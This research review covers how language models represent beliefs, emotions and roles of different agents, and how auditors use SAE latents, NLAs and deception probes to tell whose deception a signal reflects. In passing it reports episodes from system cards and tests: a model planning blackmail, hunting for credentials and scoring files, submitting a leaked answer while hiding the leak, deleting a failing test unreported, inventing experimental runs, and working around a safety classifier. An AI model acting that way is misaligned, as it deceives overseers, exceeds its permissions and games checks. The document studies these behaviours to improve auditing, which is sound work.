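Lek and colleagues also propose Flow-NLA, which trains the reconstructor to predict the range of activations that fit an explanation instead of a single best guess. This lowered the share of unsupported claims from 78–84% in their own standard NLAs to 61–73%, while the explanations remained about as useful.

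Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme are more often true than claims about specific details, and they advise reading NLAs for themes. This advice doesn't help with binding, because the two texts in a swapped pair have the same theme. They also trust a claim more if it recurs at neighbouring tokens. This test would need a separate check for roles, because a verbalizer biased towards the more plausible agent could make the same mistake at every token.

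Training for accuracy can also make explanations vague. This happened when Bazzani and Mossing rewarded true claims and penalised false ones throughout training, so they confined this to a short final phase, which made the verifiable claims considerably more accurate. A verbalizer could raise its accuracy by replacing "Alice lent Bob a book" with "one person lent another a book". *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication* (2026) offers a way to measure this loss, by scoring a description as more informative when it is true of fewer activations. For two equally likely texts that differ only in who lent the book to whom, the vague description is true of both and provides 0 bits, while the specific one provides 1 bit.

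### A swapped-pair test for descriptions

A direct test is already possible. Anthropic released an NLA for Gemma-3-27B-IT, and Dawlah and colleagues, who studied that model among others, suggest the comparison. The NLA reads layer 41, so the first step would be to confirm with a probe that the roles are present there. The test should also check that the model answers questions about the sentences correctly.

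The sentences should pair each role with each word order, as before. They should use ordinary words such as "doctor" and "teacher", because NLAs often invent proper names. Both people should be equally plausible in either role, because the verbalizer is itself a language model and could otherwise guess who treated whom. The best place to read is the end of the sentence, after both people have appeared.

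A judge who sees only the explanation would then choose between the two people or answer that the explanation doesn't specify the agent. This third option is important. Suppose two NLAs each describe 200 activations:

| | Correct agent | Wrong agent | Not specified |
|---|---|---|---|
| First NLA | 90 | 80 | 30 |
| Second NLA | 60 | 2 | 138 |

The first has more correct answers, but when it specifies an agent it is right only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. The second usually leaves the agent out, but is right 97% of the time when it includes one. The first would read better but mislead an analyst, who could rely on the second. Giving credit only when both texts in a pair come out right is a further safeguard, because an NLA that guesses would get 25% of pairs and one that always prefers the doctor would get none.

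A second test uses the reconstructor. An experimenter can swap the two people in a correct explanation, reconstruct an activation from each version, and check which reconstruction is closer to the real activation. If the correct version's isn't reliably closer, the reconstructor isn't using the roles, and training doesn't reward the verbalizer for including them.

The difference between the two reconstructions can also serve as a steering vector. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered this way after changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in an explanation, the rhyme that Claude Opus 4.6 had planned changed in about half the samples. Replacing "reward" with "penalty" made the model choose odd numbers more often, as the user had asked, although the prompt rewarded even ones. If the edit swaps the two people, the model should start to name the other one as the agent. The binding score from Dawlah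 and colleagues would show whether the roles had changed or the model had only become more likely to give one of the names. Rewording the explanation from active to passive would serve as a control, because it keeps the roles the same.

An analyst could run the same test more directly on activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about an activation, by asking who treated whom. But the question may prompt the oracle to guess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their oracles confidently made up answers, and that rewording a question changed scores by up to 10%. Propositional probes are the natural comparison for both methods because they output explicit pairings that are easy to score on the same sentences.

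## How language models represent the minds of different agents

Beliefs, goals and emotions raise the same binding problem as jobs and cities, because each belongs to someone. In a chat model, the holder may be a person in the text, the user, or the Assistant, which is the character the model plays in conversation. One activation may represent what a person in the text believes, what the user feels, and how the Assistant is about to respond, so a researcher who finds a direction for fear still has to work out whose fear it represents.

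### A character's belief and the truth in the story

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used short stories in which a character may miss an important event. In one, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker then swaps it for almond milk. A statement about the pitcher follows the story:

| | "It contains almond milk" | "It contains oat milk" |
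|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | True, and Noor believes it | False, and Noor doesn't believe it |
| Noor doesn't see the swap | True, but Noor doesn't believe it | False, but Noor believes it |

Zhu and colleagues trained linear probes on each attention head of Mistral-7B at the last token. Many heads encoded whether the statement was true. Probes for whether the protagonist believed it were at chance on most heads, but exceeded 80% accuracy on a group in the middle layers. Noor believes the statement if Noor saw the swap and the statement mentions almond milk, or if Noor missed the swap and it doesn't. No weighted sum of these two facts can pick out both cases, so the middle-layer heads must receive or compute a nonlinear combination of them.

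Steering the attention heads towards "the protagonist believes this, and it is false" raised Mistral's accuracy on false-belief questions from 33% to 66%, but lowered its accuracy on true-belief questions from 95% to 85%. The share of stories for which it answered both versions correctly rose from 31% to 58%. DeepSeek-7B's accuracy on false-belief questions rose by 27 points, but its share of stories with both answers correct only rose from 37% to 38%. In that model, steering may mainly have favoured one kind of answer. Steering along the direction of the protagonist probe alone had almost no effect on either model.

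The paper's title includes the word "self", but the corresponding label records what is true in the story. The experiment doesn't test whether the model has a view of its own that could differ from that truth. It also covers only one person's belief per story, so it doesn't show how a model separates Noor's belief from her coworker's.

*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) found that multimodal models also have heads that encode both the omniscient perspective and other people's beliefs. The representation of other people's beliefs seems more fragile. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), later work found that irrelevant changes to the prompt disturbed this representation, while the omniscient one was fairly stable. Larger and instruction-tuned models represented beliefs more reliably.

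### The lookback mechanism

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces how models keep two characters apart. In a lookback, the model copies one marker to two tokens. The earlier copy is an address, stored beside the information to be retrieved (the payload), as in the small transformer that looks up facts. The later copy is a pointer. Attention matches the pointer to the address and retrieves the payload.

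Take the version of Noor's story in which she misses the swap, followed by the question of what she believes the pitcher contains. The mechanism would work as follows:

1. The model marks characters, objects and contents by their order of mention. Noor is the first character and her coworker the second. Oat milk is the first content and almond milk the second.
2. At "oat milk", the model stores the markers of Noor and the pitcher as an address, with "first content" as the payload. At "almond milk", it stores the markers of the coworker and the pitcher, with "second content".
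3. The question brings the markers of Noor and the pitcher to the last token, where they form a pointer.
4. The pointer matches the address at "oat milk", and attention fetches "first content".
5. "First content" now acts as a pointer itself. A second lookup fetches the words "oat milk", which are the answer.

If the text states that Noor saw the coworker's swap, the model assigns a separate marker to that statement. Later tokens use this marker in a further lookup, which retrieves information about the coworker. The swap can then affect the model's answer about Noor.

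Prakash and colleagues worked out these steps on simpler stories and report that the mechanism generalises to the dataset with Noor's story. In the simpler stories, Bob fills one container with beer and Carla fills another with coffee. If Bob can't see Carla, the right answer to what he believes is in her container is "unknown", so these stories test whether a model can track ignorance more than whether it can track false belief.

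The best evidence comes from patching the last token in Llama-3-70B. The original answer was "coffee". The patch came from a story with the characters in reverse order and new drinks, where the answer was "tea". Patching after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea" in all 80 cases, so by then the last token held the answer word itself. Patching between layers 34 and 52 consistently changed the answer to "beer", which answers neither question correctly. At these layers, the patch carried the answer's position, "first content", and the model retrieved the first drink in the original story, which was beer.

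The character is part of an address, so the model doesn't need a separate direction for Bob's beliefs. Bob's marker encodes order, like the markers models use for boxes and their contents, so it would go to Carla if the story introduced her first. Prakash and colleagues also studied Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B, but they always used two characters, so they could not establish exactly what the lookup for seeing retrieves.

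### Belief and reality share a slot

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) tests whether a model stores a believed colour differently from a real one. It uses texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model then completes a sentence about what Anna thinks or about the facts. Steele and colleagues trained a search method to find small subspaces where copying in the contents from another text changes the model's answer.

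At the colour word, the subspace that controlled answers about Anna's belief also controlled answers about reality, with 87–95% of its full effect in Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B. This subspace stores a colour without marking it as believed or real. A linear probe on a smaller Qwen model could still tell believed colours from real ones perfectly at the same token, so the distinction is present there, but outside the subspace that controls the answer.

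The separation between belief and reality questions appeared at the last token of the question. Steele and colleagues copied a subspace at that token from a text about a different object in a different colour. The model then answered with the cup's believed colour if that text concerned a belief, and with its real colour if the text concerned reality. This worked in all 90 test cases per model, and the other object's colour never appeared in the answers. The belief and reality subspaces, which they call routers, were nearly perpendicular, and each had at most 16% as much effect on the other kind of question as on its own. Removing the belief router from OLMo-2 cut its accuracy on belief questions from 96% to 0%, so the model seems to depend on it in normal use.

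These texts have only one believer, so the router could represent "Anna's belief" or just "someone's belief". It may also represent more than belief. In the companion paper *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) trained subspaces to each control one kind of context, such as a belief, a fiction, a counterfactual or the past. Each subspace also controlled the other kinds, with average transfer of 0.71–0.89 across three model families, where 1 is full control.

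Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, found even wider sharing when they compared false beliefs with outdated photographs and with Python code. After `b = a.copy()`, the list `b` keeps its old contents when `a` changes, just as a person who missed an event keeps an outdated belief. After `b = a`, `b` changes along with `a`. They patched all 1,920 attention heads of Qwen2.5-14B one at a time and measured the effect of each on the answer. The heads that distinguished outdated from current versions were largely the same in all three tasks, with correlations of 0.76–0.90. A later group of heads retrieved the answer.

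Sahin and colleagues also steered 22 of these heads. On belief questions, a direction computed from photographs raised the alternative answer's score relative to the correct one by 23.2, compared with 20.9 for a direction computed from beliefs and 15.6 for one from code. Directions transferred less well to photograph and code questions, where those from other tasks had 23–68% of the effect of the task's own direction. The part of the representation shared across tasks seems to mean "use the old version", whether a person, a photograph or a list holds it. The researchers leave open how a model would select Alice's stored value over Bob's.

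### Emotions of the present speaker

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling one of 171 emotions. The vector for an emotion is the average activation over its stories minus the average over all emotions.

These vectors mostly track the emotion relevant at the current token. Across eight prompts where the user's mood should differ from the Assistant's, activations at the end of the user's message barely correlated with those at the colon before the Assistant's reply ($r = 0.11$). Activations at the colon predicted the emotions in the reply well ($r = 0.87$). But a vector active during the user's turn doesn't necessarily represent the user's emotion. When a cheerful user reported taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol instead of 1,000 mg, the "terrified" vector became more active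 during the user's message, apparently reflecting a danger the user hadn't noticed.

To separate holders properly, Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues in which the human and the Assistant had independently chosen emotions. They computed vectors for each party's emotion on each party's turns:

| | On the human's turns | On the Assistant's turns |
|---|---|---|
| Human's emotion | Present speaker | Other speaker |
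| Assistant's emotion | Other speaker | Present speaker |

The present-speaker vectors were very similar whether the speaker was the Human or the Assistant, and so were the other-speaker vectors. The present-speaker vectors were nearly perpendicular to the other-speaker vectors. Replacing "Human" and "Assistant" with generic characters gave much the same result. The model therefore distinguishes the present speaker's anger from the other speaker's, but represents each in the same way whichever of them is the Assistant. The label "present speaker" may itself be too narrow, since vectors from third-person stories are also close to the present-speaker vectors.

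In 16 texts where one person describes two others in the form "A is calm but B is angry", the vector for A's emotion rose in later layers when the text mentioned A again, while the vector for B's emotion stayed low. The model seems to retrieve a person's emotion when it is needed, much as in the lookback mechanism.

Sofroniew and colleagues also searched for a representation of a character's emotion that is present at every token, even when the character hides the emotion. A classifier identified the correct emotion out of 15 in 39–83% of cases, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7% by chance. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated the classifier most had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. The researchers suspect that if a lasting state exists, the model represents it nonlinearly or stores it in the attention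 keys and values.

A vector can influence the Assistant's behaviour without being specific to the Assistant. In a test scenario, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 read emails about an executive's affair, which it could use for blackmail. The "desperate" vector was active both when the executive begged a colleague to keep the secret and when the Assistant planned the blackmail. Strengthening the vector made blackmail more frequent.

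### Traits, personas and the user

Researchers usually build a persona vector by giving a model opposite instructions and comparing its activations. *Neural Transparency* (2025) describes this for Llama-3.2-3B. One set of system prompts tells the model to show a trait such as empathy or sycophancy, and another tells it to show the opposite. The vector is the difference between the average activations under the two sets.

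This contrast doesn't determine whose trait the vector represents. Suppose that sycophancy can add three components to an activation: $\tau$ when anyone in the text is sycophantic, $\sigma$ when the present speaker is, and $\alpha$ when the Assistant is. With two further contrasts, one for a sycophantic user on the user's own turns and one for a third person whom the text describes, the differences are

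$$\Delta_{\text{Assistant}} = \tau + \sigma + \alpha, \qquad \Delta_{\text{user}} = \tau + \sigma, \qquad \Delta_{\text{third person}} = \tau$$

The standard persona vector is the first of these and mixes all three components. Subtracting the second from it isolates what is specific to the Assistant. For emotions, the similarity between the two present-speaker sets suggests that $\alpha$ is small. The same may be true of sycophancy, but a vector from opposite system prompts can't show whether it is.

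*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) comes closer to separating the agents that hold a trait. It builds vectors for the model's own altruism and forgiveness, and for its expectations of other agents. The altruism vector comes from 50 moral dilemmas, each with five prompts that encourage altruistic answers and five that discourage them. If the vector for expecting generosity from others pointed in the same direction as the model's own altruism vector, that would suggest the two share a component like $\tau$.

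Some directions represent who is speaking instead of a trait. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) takes the default Assistant's average activation and subtracts the average over other roles the model plays. In Qwen 3 32B, vectors for traits such as "transparent" and "grounded" lean towards the Assistant's end of this axis, while "enigmatic" and "dramatic" lean towards the other end. Because the axis is related to many traits, a high value along it doesn't establish that any particular trait is present.

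*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) similarly studies a vector for the user's role. Most Assistant traits, especially "accommodating", "rational" and "cooperative", point away from this vector, while "deferential" and "patient" point slightly towards it. The similarities are modest. The vector represents speaking as a user, rather than a particular user's attributes, such as being elderly or angry.

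SAE latents also distinguish speakers. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared Gemma-3-4B-IT answering as the Assistant, playing one of four personas, and writing stories about characters. They selected latents that activated differently across these settings on pronouns and on the tokens between turns. In the middle layer they studied, the Assistant shared 44 of these latents with the personas but only 7 with the story setting. Strengthening certain early-layer latents made the Assistant interrupt a roleplay to comment on it. They report that the key findings also hold for Llama-3.1-8B.

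These counts exclude latents that were about equally common in every setting, so they don't measure how much the settings share overall. Latents for speakers don't show by themselves which speaker has a trait such as cruelty.

### Whose knowledge does a probe find?

Language models train on text by people who disagree with one another. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) argues that a model therefore has no fixed set of beliefs at the start of a text and infers a hypothetical author's beliefs from the context. To predict the next sentence of a text arguing that a vegetable is sentient, for example, a model needs some idea of what else such an author would believe.

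This is a problem for anyone looking for the model's own knowledge, as researchers at Google DeepMind argued. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, examined contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe without labels. It adds "Yes" to a question to form $x^+$ and "No" to form $x^-$, then minimises

$$\left[p(x^+) - \left(1 - p(x^-)\right)\right]^2 + \min\left\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\right\}^2$$

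where $p$ is the probe's output. The first term favours probabilities that add up to one, and the second favours confident answers. The hope was that few features besides knowledge would satisfy both.

Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe can make both loss terms zero by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. Let $h$ be 1 for questions with the property and 0 for the rest, and set $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$. The first term becomes $(h - h)^2 = 0$, and the second is 0 because either $h$ or $1 - h$ is 0. A probe for "Alice would say yes" can therefore have as low a loss as a probe for "the answer is yes". The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe, or that a linear probe can express the property.

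Probes trained without labels can learn to predict a character's opinion instead of the intended answer. Farquhar and colleagues gave the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla film reviews into which they had inserted a randomly chosen opinion from "Alice". Contrast-consistent search and two other unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a subtler version, example answers showed that Alice always misclassifies texts about companies. Almost half of the probes from contrast-consistent search then predicted her wrong answer on new company texts, although the probes differed only in their random starting values. The other two methods remained accurate.

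They conclude that better consistency tests will probably have the same problem, because a simulated person's beliefs can be as consistent as knowledge. But their experiments don't prove that any probe read a simulated belief. They point out that the probe in the film experiment may only have detected whether Alice's word, "positive" or "negative", matched the word at the end of the prompt.

Labels help only partly in distinguishing what a simulated agent believes from what the model knows. A supervised probe worked well in all the experiments, but its labels are based on what people know. If a simulated expert agrees with those labels, a probe trained on them could be detecting either the expert's beliefs or the model's knowledge.

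The later work on belief and reality gives mixed evidence. The shared slot for colours supports the worry, since a believed value and a real one can look alike, but the separate routers suggest that the model distinguishes the two when a question requires it. However, "reality" in those experiments means what is true in the text. A stricter test would use a text that places Paris in Italy, with a character who believes it is in Spain. A direction that still indicated France would be a much better candidate for the model's own knowledge.

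### Which codes are specific to a holder

| Attribute | Models | What the code separates | What holders share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A character's belief and the truth in the text | Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5, OLMo-2 | Belief and reality, when the model answers a question | The slot for the value itself |
| Beliefs of two characters | Llama-3-70B, Llama-3.1-405B, Qwen2.5-14B | First and second character, by order markers | The lookup mechanism |
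| Whether a belief is outdated | Qwen2.5-14B | Old and current versions | One direction for people, photographs and code |
| Emotions | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Present and other speaker | The same vectors for the user, the Assistant and other characters |
| Role of the speaker | Gemma-3-4B-IT, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen 3 32B | The Assistant and other personas | Many latents of the Assistant and the personas it plays |

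The evidence that models use a separate code for each agent is strongest for beliefs, where interventions changed which agent's version of the facts the model reported. For emotions, the evidence favors a code shared across agents over one reserved for the Assistant. Traits such as sycophancy could be represented either way, and none of these experiments distinguishes one agent's goals from another's.

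## Assigning a goal, belief or trait to the right agent in an audit

Suppose an auditor finds that an SAE latent labelled "deception" is active in a conversation between a user and a chat model. The model may be deceiving the user, voicing a dishonest character in a story or summarising a news report about fraud, or it may suspect that the user is lying. As Dawlah and colleagues point out, "the model plans to deceive the user" contains the same concepts as "the user plans to deceive the model". An alignment audit, which searches an AI system for hidden or unintended behaviour, therefore has to identify the holder of the deception, goal or belief, meaning the agent it belongs to.

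### Crossing holders with traits

An auditor can start by listing the agents that might hold the goal, belief or trait. For a chat model, these include the Assistant, the user, a character the Assistant is playing, a person in a document, and another AI agent whose work the model is reviewing. The list may never be complete, because Farquhar, Varma and colleagues expect very capable models to represent the knowledge of many other agents, perhaps including one that is almost identical to the model but wrong about the point being tested.

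The next step is to write transcripts with and without the trait for each holder, in wording as similar as possible. For example, in a used-car sale by chat, an opening note states that the seller knows the brakes failed inspection, and the seller then says the brakes are fine. In the honest version, the note has "passed" instead of "failed". The Assistant is the seller in half of the transcripts, and the user is the seller in the other half. The word "failed" then occurs equally often with both holders, so a latent that responds only to this word will not distinguish between them.

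The auditor then records the latent's activation at each token, separately for each speaker's turns, because averaging over a whole conversation can hide an effect. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession* examined a model that Anthropic had trained to deceive. Forty-three latents distinguished responses that concealed something from responses that confessed it, after a correction for the number of latents tested. The difference appeared on the Assistant's turns alone but vanished in averages over the full conversation. A comparison with the original model suggested that the deceptive training had created only some of these differences, and that others reflected existing language patterns that the training had strengthened.

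From these recordings, the auditor computes the holder-by-trait interaction. If $m$ is the latent's average activation, $A$ stands for the Assistant as seller and $U$ for the user as seller, it is

$$I = \left(m_{A,\text{lie}} - m_{A,\text{honest}}\right) - \left(m_{U,\text{lie}} - m_{U,\text{honest}}\right)$$

The following numbers are invented and describe the latent at the sentence about the brakes:

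| | Seller lies | Seller is honest | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant is the seller | 6.1 | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| User is the seller | 5.9 | 0.9 | 5.0 |

This latent detects the lie very well, but the interaction is only 0.1, so the latent gives almost no information about who is lying. If the user's lie had raised the activation only to 1.2, the interaction would be $5.1 - 0.3 = 4.8$, and the latent would be a candidate detector of the Assistant's own lies.

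It would be only a candidate, because the result can depend on whose turn the auditor measures. The table uses the seller's own turn, where a latent for "the present speaker is lying" would give the same numbers as a latent for lying in general. If the auditor measured only the Assistant's turns, the present-speaker latent would look specific to the Assistant, because it would be active when the Assistant lies and inactive when the user has lied. This mistake is easy to make if lying works like emotions, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 has separate codes for the present speaker's emotions and the other speaker's, but not for the Assistant's and the user's. The auditor can detect it by computing $I$ on both parties' turns, because a present-speaker latent has a positive $I$ on the Assistant's turns and a negative $I$ on the user's.

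The SAE's threshold can also create an interaction. Suppose a latent's input before the threshold is 3 when the Assistant lies, 1 when the user lies, −1 when the Assistant is honest and −3 when the user is honest. Lying raises the input by 4 for both speakers, so the interaction is zero. After the threshold, the values are 3, 1, 0 and 0. Lying now raises the value by 3 for the Assistant and 1 for the user, so the interaction is 2. The latent responds more strongly to the Assistant's lies but still responds to the user's, so a monitor that relied on it would raise false alarms.

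Two further comparisons are harder and more informative. In one, the Assistant writes a dishonest seller's lines for a story the user requested, so the speaker and the words are the same as in a real lie. In the other, which suits models that act as agents, the auditor shows the model a log of dishonest actions, once as its own earlier steps and once as another agent's work that it has to review.

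### Checking the pairing and intervening

If a latent passes these tests, the auditor should check it with a method that can detect which attribute belongs to which entity. Binding vectors could show whether the token where the latent is active belongs with the Assistant or with the user, although researchers have tested them on names, countries and jobs, not on lying. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) could help if its descriptions identify the right liar in both members of a swapped pair. The Jacobian lens's word lists are a poor choice because Dawlah and colleagues could not reliably read roles from them.

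The last step is to intervene and see whose behaviour changes. Weakening the latent should have different effects depending on what it represents:

| What the latent represents | Expected effect of weakening it |
|---|---|
| The Assistant's plan to lie | The Assistant discloses the faulty brakes |
| The Assistant's suspicion of the user | The Assistant accepts the user's claims more readily |
| A character's dishonesty | The character becomes more honest, and the Assistant's answers outside the story stay the same |
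| Deception in a document | The Assistant's summary mentions the deception less |

A latent for deception in general could produce all four effects. An auditor who tests only the first setting would see the Assistant become more honest and might wrongly conclude that the latent represents the Assistant's own plans.

The direction of an effect can also mislead. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on safety tests published with the model's release, describes an episode in which the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials it had not been given. Weakening a latent for "unsafe and risky code" made the model do the task by ordinary means. Strengthening the latent also suppressed the search, because the model then described the task as unsafe and refused. Anthropic suggests that the latent represents both the risky action and its badness.

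If weakening a latent has no effect, that is also weak evidence that the model isn't being deceptive. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to detect deceptive answers, then repeatedly removed the direction they had found and searched for another. They found about 20 directions in a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in larger models. Weakening one latent may therefore change little even if the model is deceiving someone.

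Auditors can avoid some of these problems by changing the situation. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) recommends comparing a model's behaviour under different incentives and levels of oversight. If the Assistant hides the faulty brakes only when it earns a commission and the buyer can't inspect the car, it is probably responding to the chance to lie successfully.

### Rare events and false alarms

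Even a sensitive latent can produce mostly false alarms if the model itself is rarely the one deceiving. In an invented example, an auditor searches 100,000 transcripts that involve deception, and the model is the deceiver in 1 of every 1,000. The latent is active in 90% of the transcripts where the model is the deceiver and in 20% of the others.

| | Transcripts | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| The model is deceiving someone | 100 | 90 |
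| All other text about deception | 99,900 | 19,980 |

Only 90 of the 20,070 alarms, or about 0.45%, are true. Detecting every guilty transcript would raise this share only to 0.5%. For half of the alarms to be true, the latent could be active in only 0.09% of the other transcripts. A second check on the holder that dismissed 95% of the false alarms and kept 80% of the true ones would leave 72 true and 999 false alarms, raising the share to 6.7%.

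*AgentDecept* (2026) reports measured detection rates for a probe for falsification by AI agents, which had an AUROC of 0.979. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a threshold that 2% of neutral turns exceeded, the probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive transcripts. With a threshold that 1% exceeded, it caught only 18.9%. If 1 transcript in 1,000 were deceptive and each had a single turn, 2.8% of alarms would be true at the first threshold and 1.9% at the second. The share would fall because the stricter threshold halves the false alarms but loses two thirds of the true ones. Real transcripts have many turns, which would add false alarms, and the probe would probably flag text about someone else's deception more often than neutral turns.

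The probe's success is also weak evidence about which agent held the deceptive intent. The deceptive agent was a Gemini model, but the activations came from GLM-4.7-Flash, which was only reading the Gemini agent's transcripts. The same kind of probe might therefore work well on a model's own transcripts without detecting anything specific to that model's intentions.

### Deception probes and the labels they need

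To test a deception detector, an auditor needs examples where the model is definitely deceiving someone. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have such examples. The paper is about strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve something.

An auditor can mistake a habit for a strategy. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden, may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, it is probably not thinking about what the owner believes. Similarly, a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users called Alice may just be producing a trained response.

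When a model lies in role-play, the lie may belong to the character it is playing. MASK, a test of honesty, includes a prompt that casts the model as a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that everything was secure, but it also described the agent's rigid posture and calm face, as a novelist would. When Smith and colleagues asked it what job the writer of such prompts probably had, it often answered "AI safety researcher". The model may therefore have been writing a story that it didn't expect anyone to believe.

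Prompts may also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then had great difficulty getting Gemini to abandon this identity. But after the MASK prompts, a simple request to stop role-playing almost always worked. If the Qwen prompt changed Gemini's belief about itself, Gemini was mistaken rather than lying when it said "I am Qwen".

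A model's written reasoning would be enough to label many of these cases, because it often includes a stated intention to deceive. But a probe tested only on such cases may have learned to detect words about deceiving, and could then miss deception when the plan isn't written down.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, avoid part of the problem by fixing the holder in their definition. They count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the default Assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, which answered questions both as the ordinary Assistant and as one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician.

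At first, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed just by recognising the character's prompt. The researchers then placed the true and false answers after the same character prompt, which removes this clue. These are the AUROC scores of five probes on Llama 3.3 70B:

| What the probe was trained on | Original prompts | Same character prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to the question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 |
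| True facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Stories in which a character has a reason to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 |
| Honest and dishonest replies in the same context | 0.906 | 0.901 |
| Facts, including some with instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 |

The first two probes seemed good, but they ranked false answers above true ones more often than not once the prompts were the same. Von Klinski and colleagues designed the last probe. Its training data includes true answers that break an instruction, so that it can't learn to treat obedience as honesty. Most earlier probes seem to have learned to do this. When the correct answer broke a formatting rule and the wrong answer followed it, all but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4, and that one ranked answers backwards on some of the other tests.

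Another test used a character who privately held a false belief, such as 7 × 6 = 13, but had no instruction to state it. Several earlier probes still tracked the truth almost perfectly, but others scored only 0.62–0.79, so a character's belief can interfere with some lie detectors.

The definition has a drawback, since it counts a model as lying when it plays a flat-earther at the user's request. Even a perfect probe of this kind would detect only a contradiction with the default Assistant's beliefs, not an intention to deceive. Lies also vary, and *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that detectors often fail on new types of lie, particularly when the transcript alone doesn't reveal the lie, which is when an auditor most needs a probe.

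### Features in system cards

Developers already use features as evidence about their own models. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights September 25* (2025), the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 introduced audits based on the model's internal workings. By February 2026, Anthropic was experimenting with SAE features, activation oracles and attribution graphs in its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless actions, and that its analyses indicated the model was aware it was breaking the rules.

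The card for Claude Mythos Preview gives the most detail on SAEs. Anthropic identified latents for concepts such as deception and reward hacking, then searched training transcripts for activations above the 99th percentile of a reference set. This threshold flags about 1% of ordinary transcripts whatever they contain, so the later filtering is important. Claude grouped the flagged transcripts, and the pipeline discarded groups where the model had only been reading about the concept or writing fiction. People then reviewed the most worrying groups. The filter is a rough test of whether the concept applies to the model itself, and it relies on the transcripts, not the latents.

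In one of the remaining episodes, a latent for "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched a computer for files about how its task would be scored. The card also examines separate sessions from Anthropic's internal use of its coding tool, Claude Code. In one, the model had been told not to read certain database records, but it wrote an overly broad query that returned the answer to its task. No worrying latents were active when it wrote the query, which suggests an accident. Latents for cheating and privileged information became active once the answer appeared. The model then submitted the leaked value without disclosing the leak, and widened its confidence interval to look "tight but not implausibly tight".

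In the database episode, the model wrote down its reasons for hiding the leak, and the timing of the latents fits that account. This is good evidence of concealment, but most of it comes from the transcript. Anthropic reports no steering experiment for the episode, and no comparison in which the model reads the same log presented as another agent's work. The GLM probe's success on Gemini transcripts suggests that some of the latents might well be active in either case, so their activity alone may not show that the states are the model's own.

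A third episode shows why a latent's label isn't enough even when the holder is clear. A safety classifier blocked the model from adding a dangerous permission setting to a script. The model left a place for the user to add the setting later, and latents for secrecy and policy violations became active as it wrote this plan. But a prose readout of the activations described the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the latents tracked the evasion of a check, but not a belief that evading it was wrong.

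A model may still have a belief or goal when no SAE latent for it is active. In another episode, the model deleted a test file that its changes had broken and didn't mention this in its report. Prose readouts referred to a possible grader at about 10% of tokens, but Anthropic found no SAE latent for awareness of a grader. It suspects that the SAE was too small to have learned one.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) relies on NLAs. A Claude-based investigator looked for places where the NLA's description differed from what the model had written, and people reviewed the groups of cases it found. In one case, the model claimed that a new game strategy had won "in my runs", although it had no means of running code. The NLA described the passage as an invented experiment. The transcript proves that the claim was false, and the NLA's description is evidence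 that the model represented it as false.

The same card reports cases where the model took a major step that the user had not requested, but internally represented the user as having approved it. This binding error has practical consequences because it assigns approval to someone who never gave it. Auditors can confirm from the transcript that the user didn't approve, but the evidence that the model represented the user as approving comes from the NLA, and NLAs often produce false claims about specific details.

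### Auditing games and features as leads

In these system-card cases, nobody knows for certain what the model intended. In auditing games, researchers avoid this problem by planting a hidden behaviour for investigators to find. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believed would score well with reward models, the programs that rate answers during training. Three of four teams discovered this objective. The successful teams' methods included SAEs, prompts designed to expose the behaviour and searches of the training data, so the result doesn't isolate the SAEs' contribution. The features also didn't have to show that the objective belonged to the model. The researchers already knew this because they had trained it in and confirmed that it extended to behaviours they had never rewarded.

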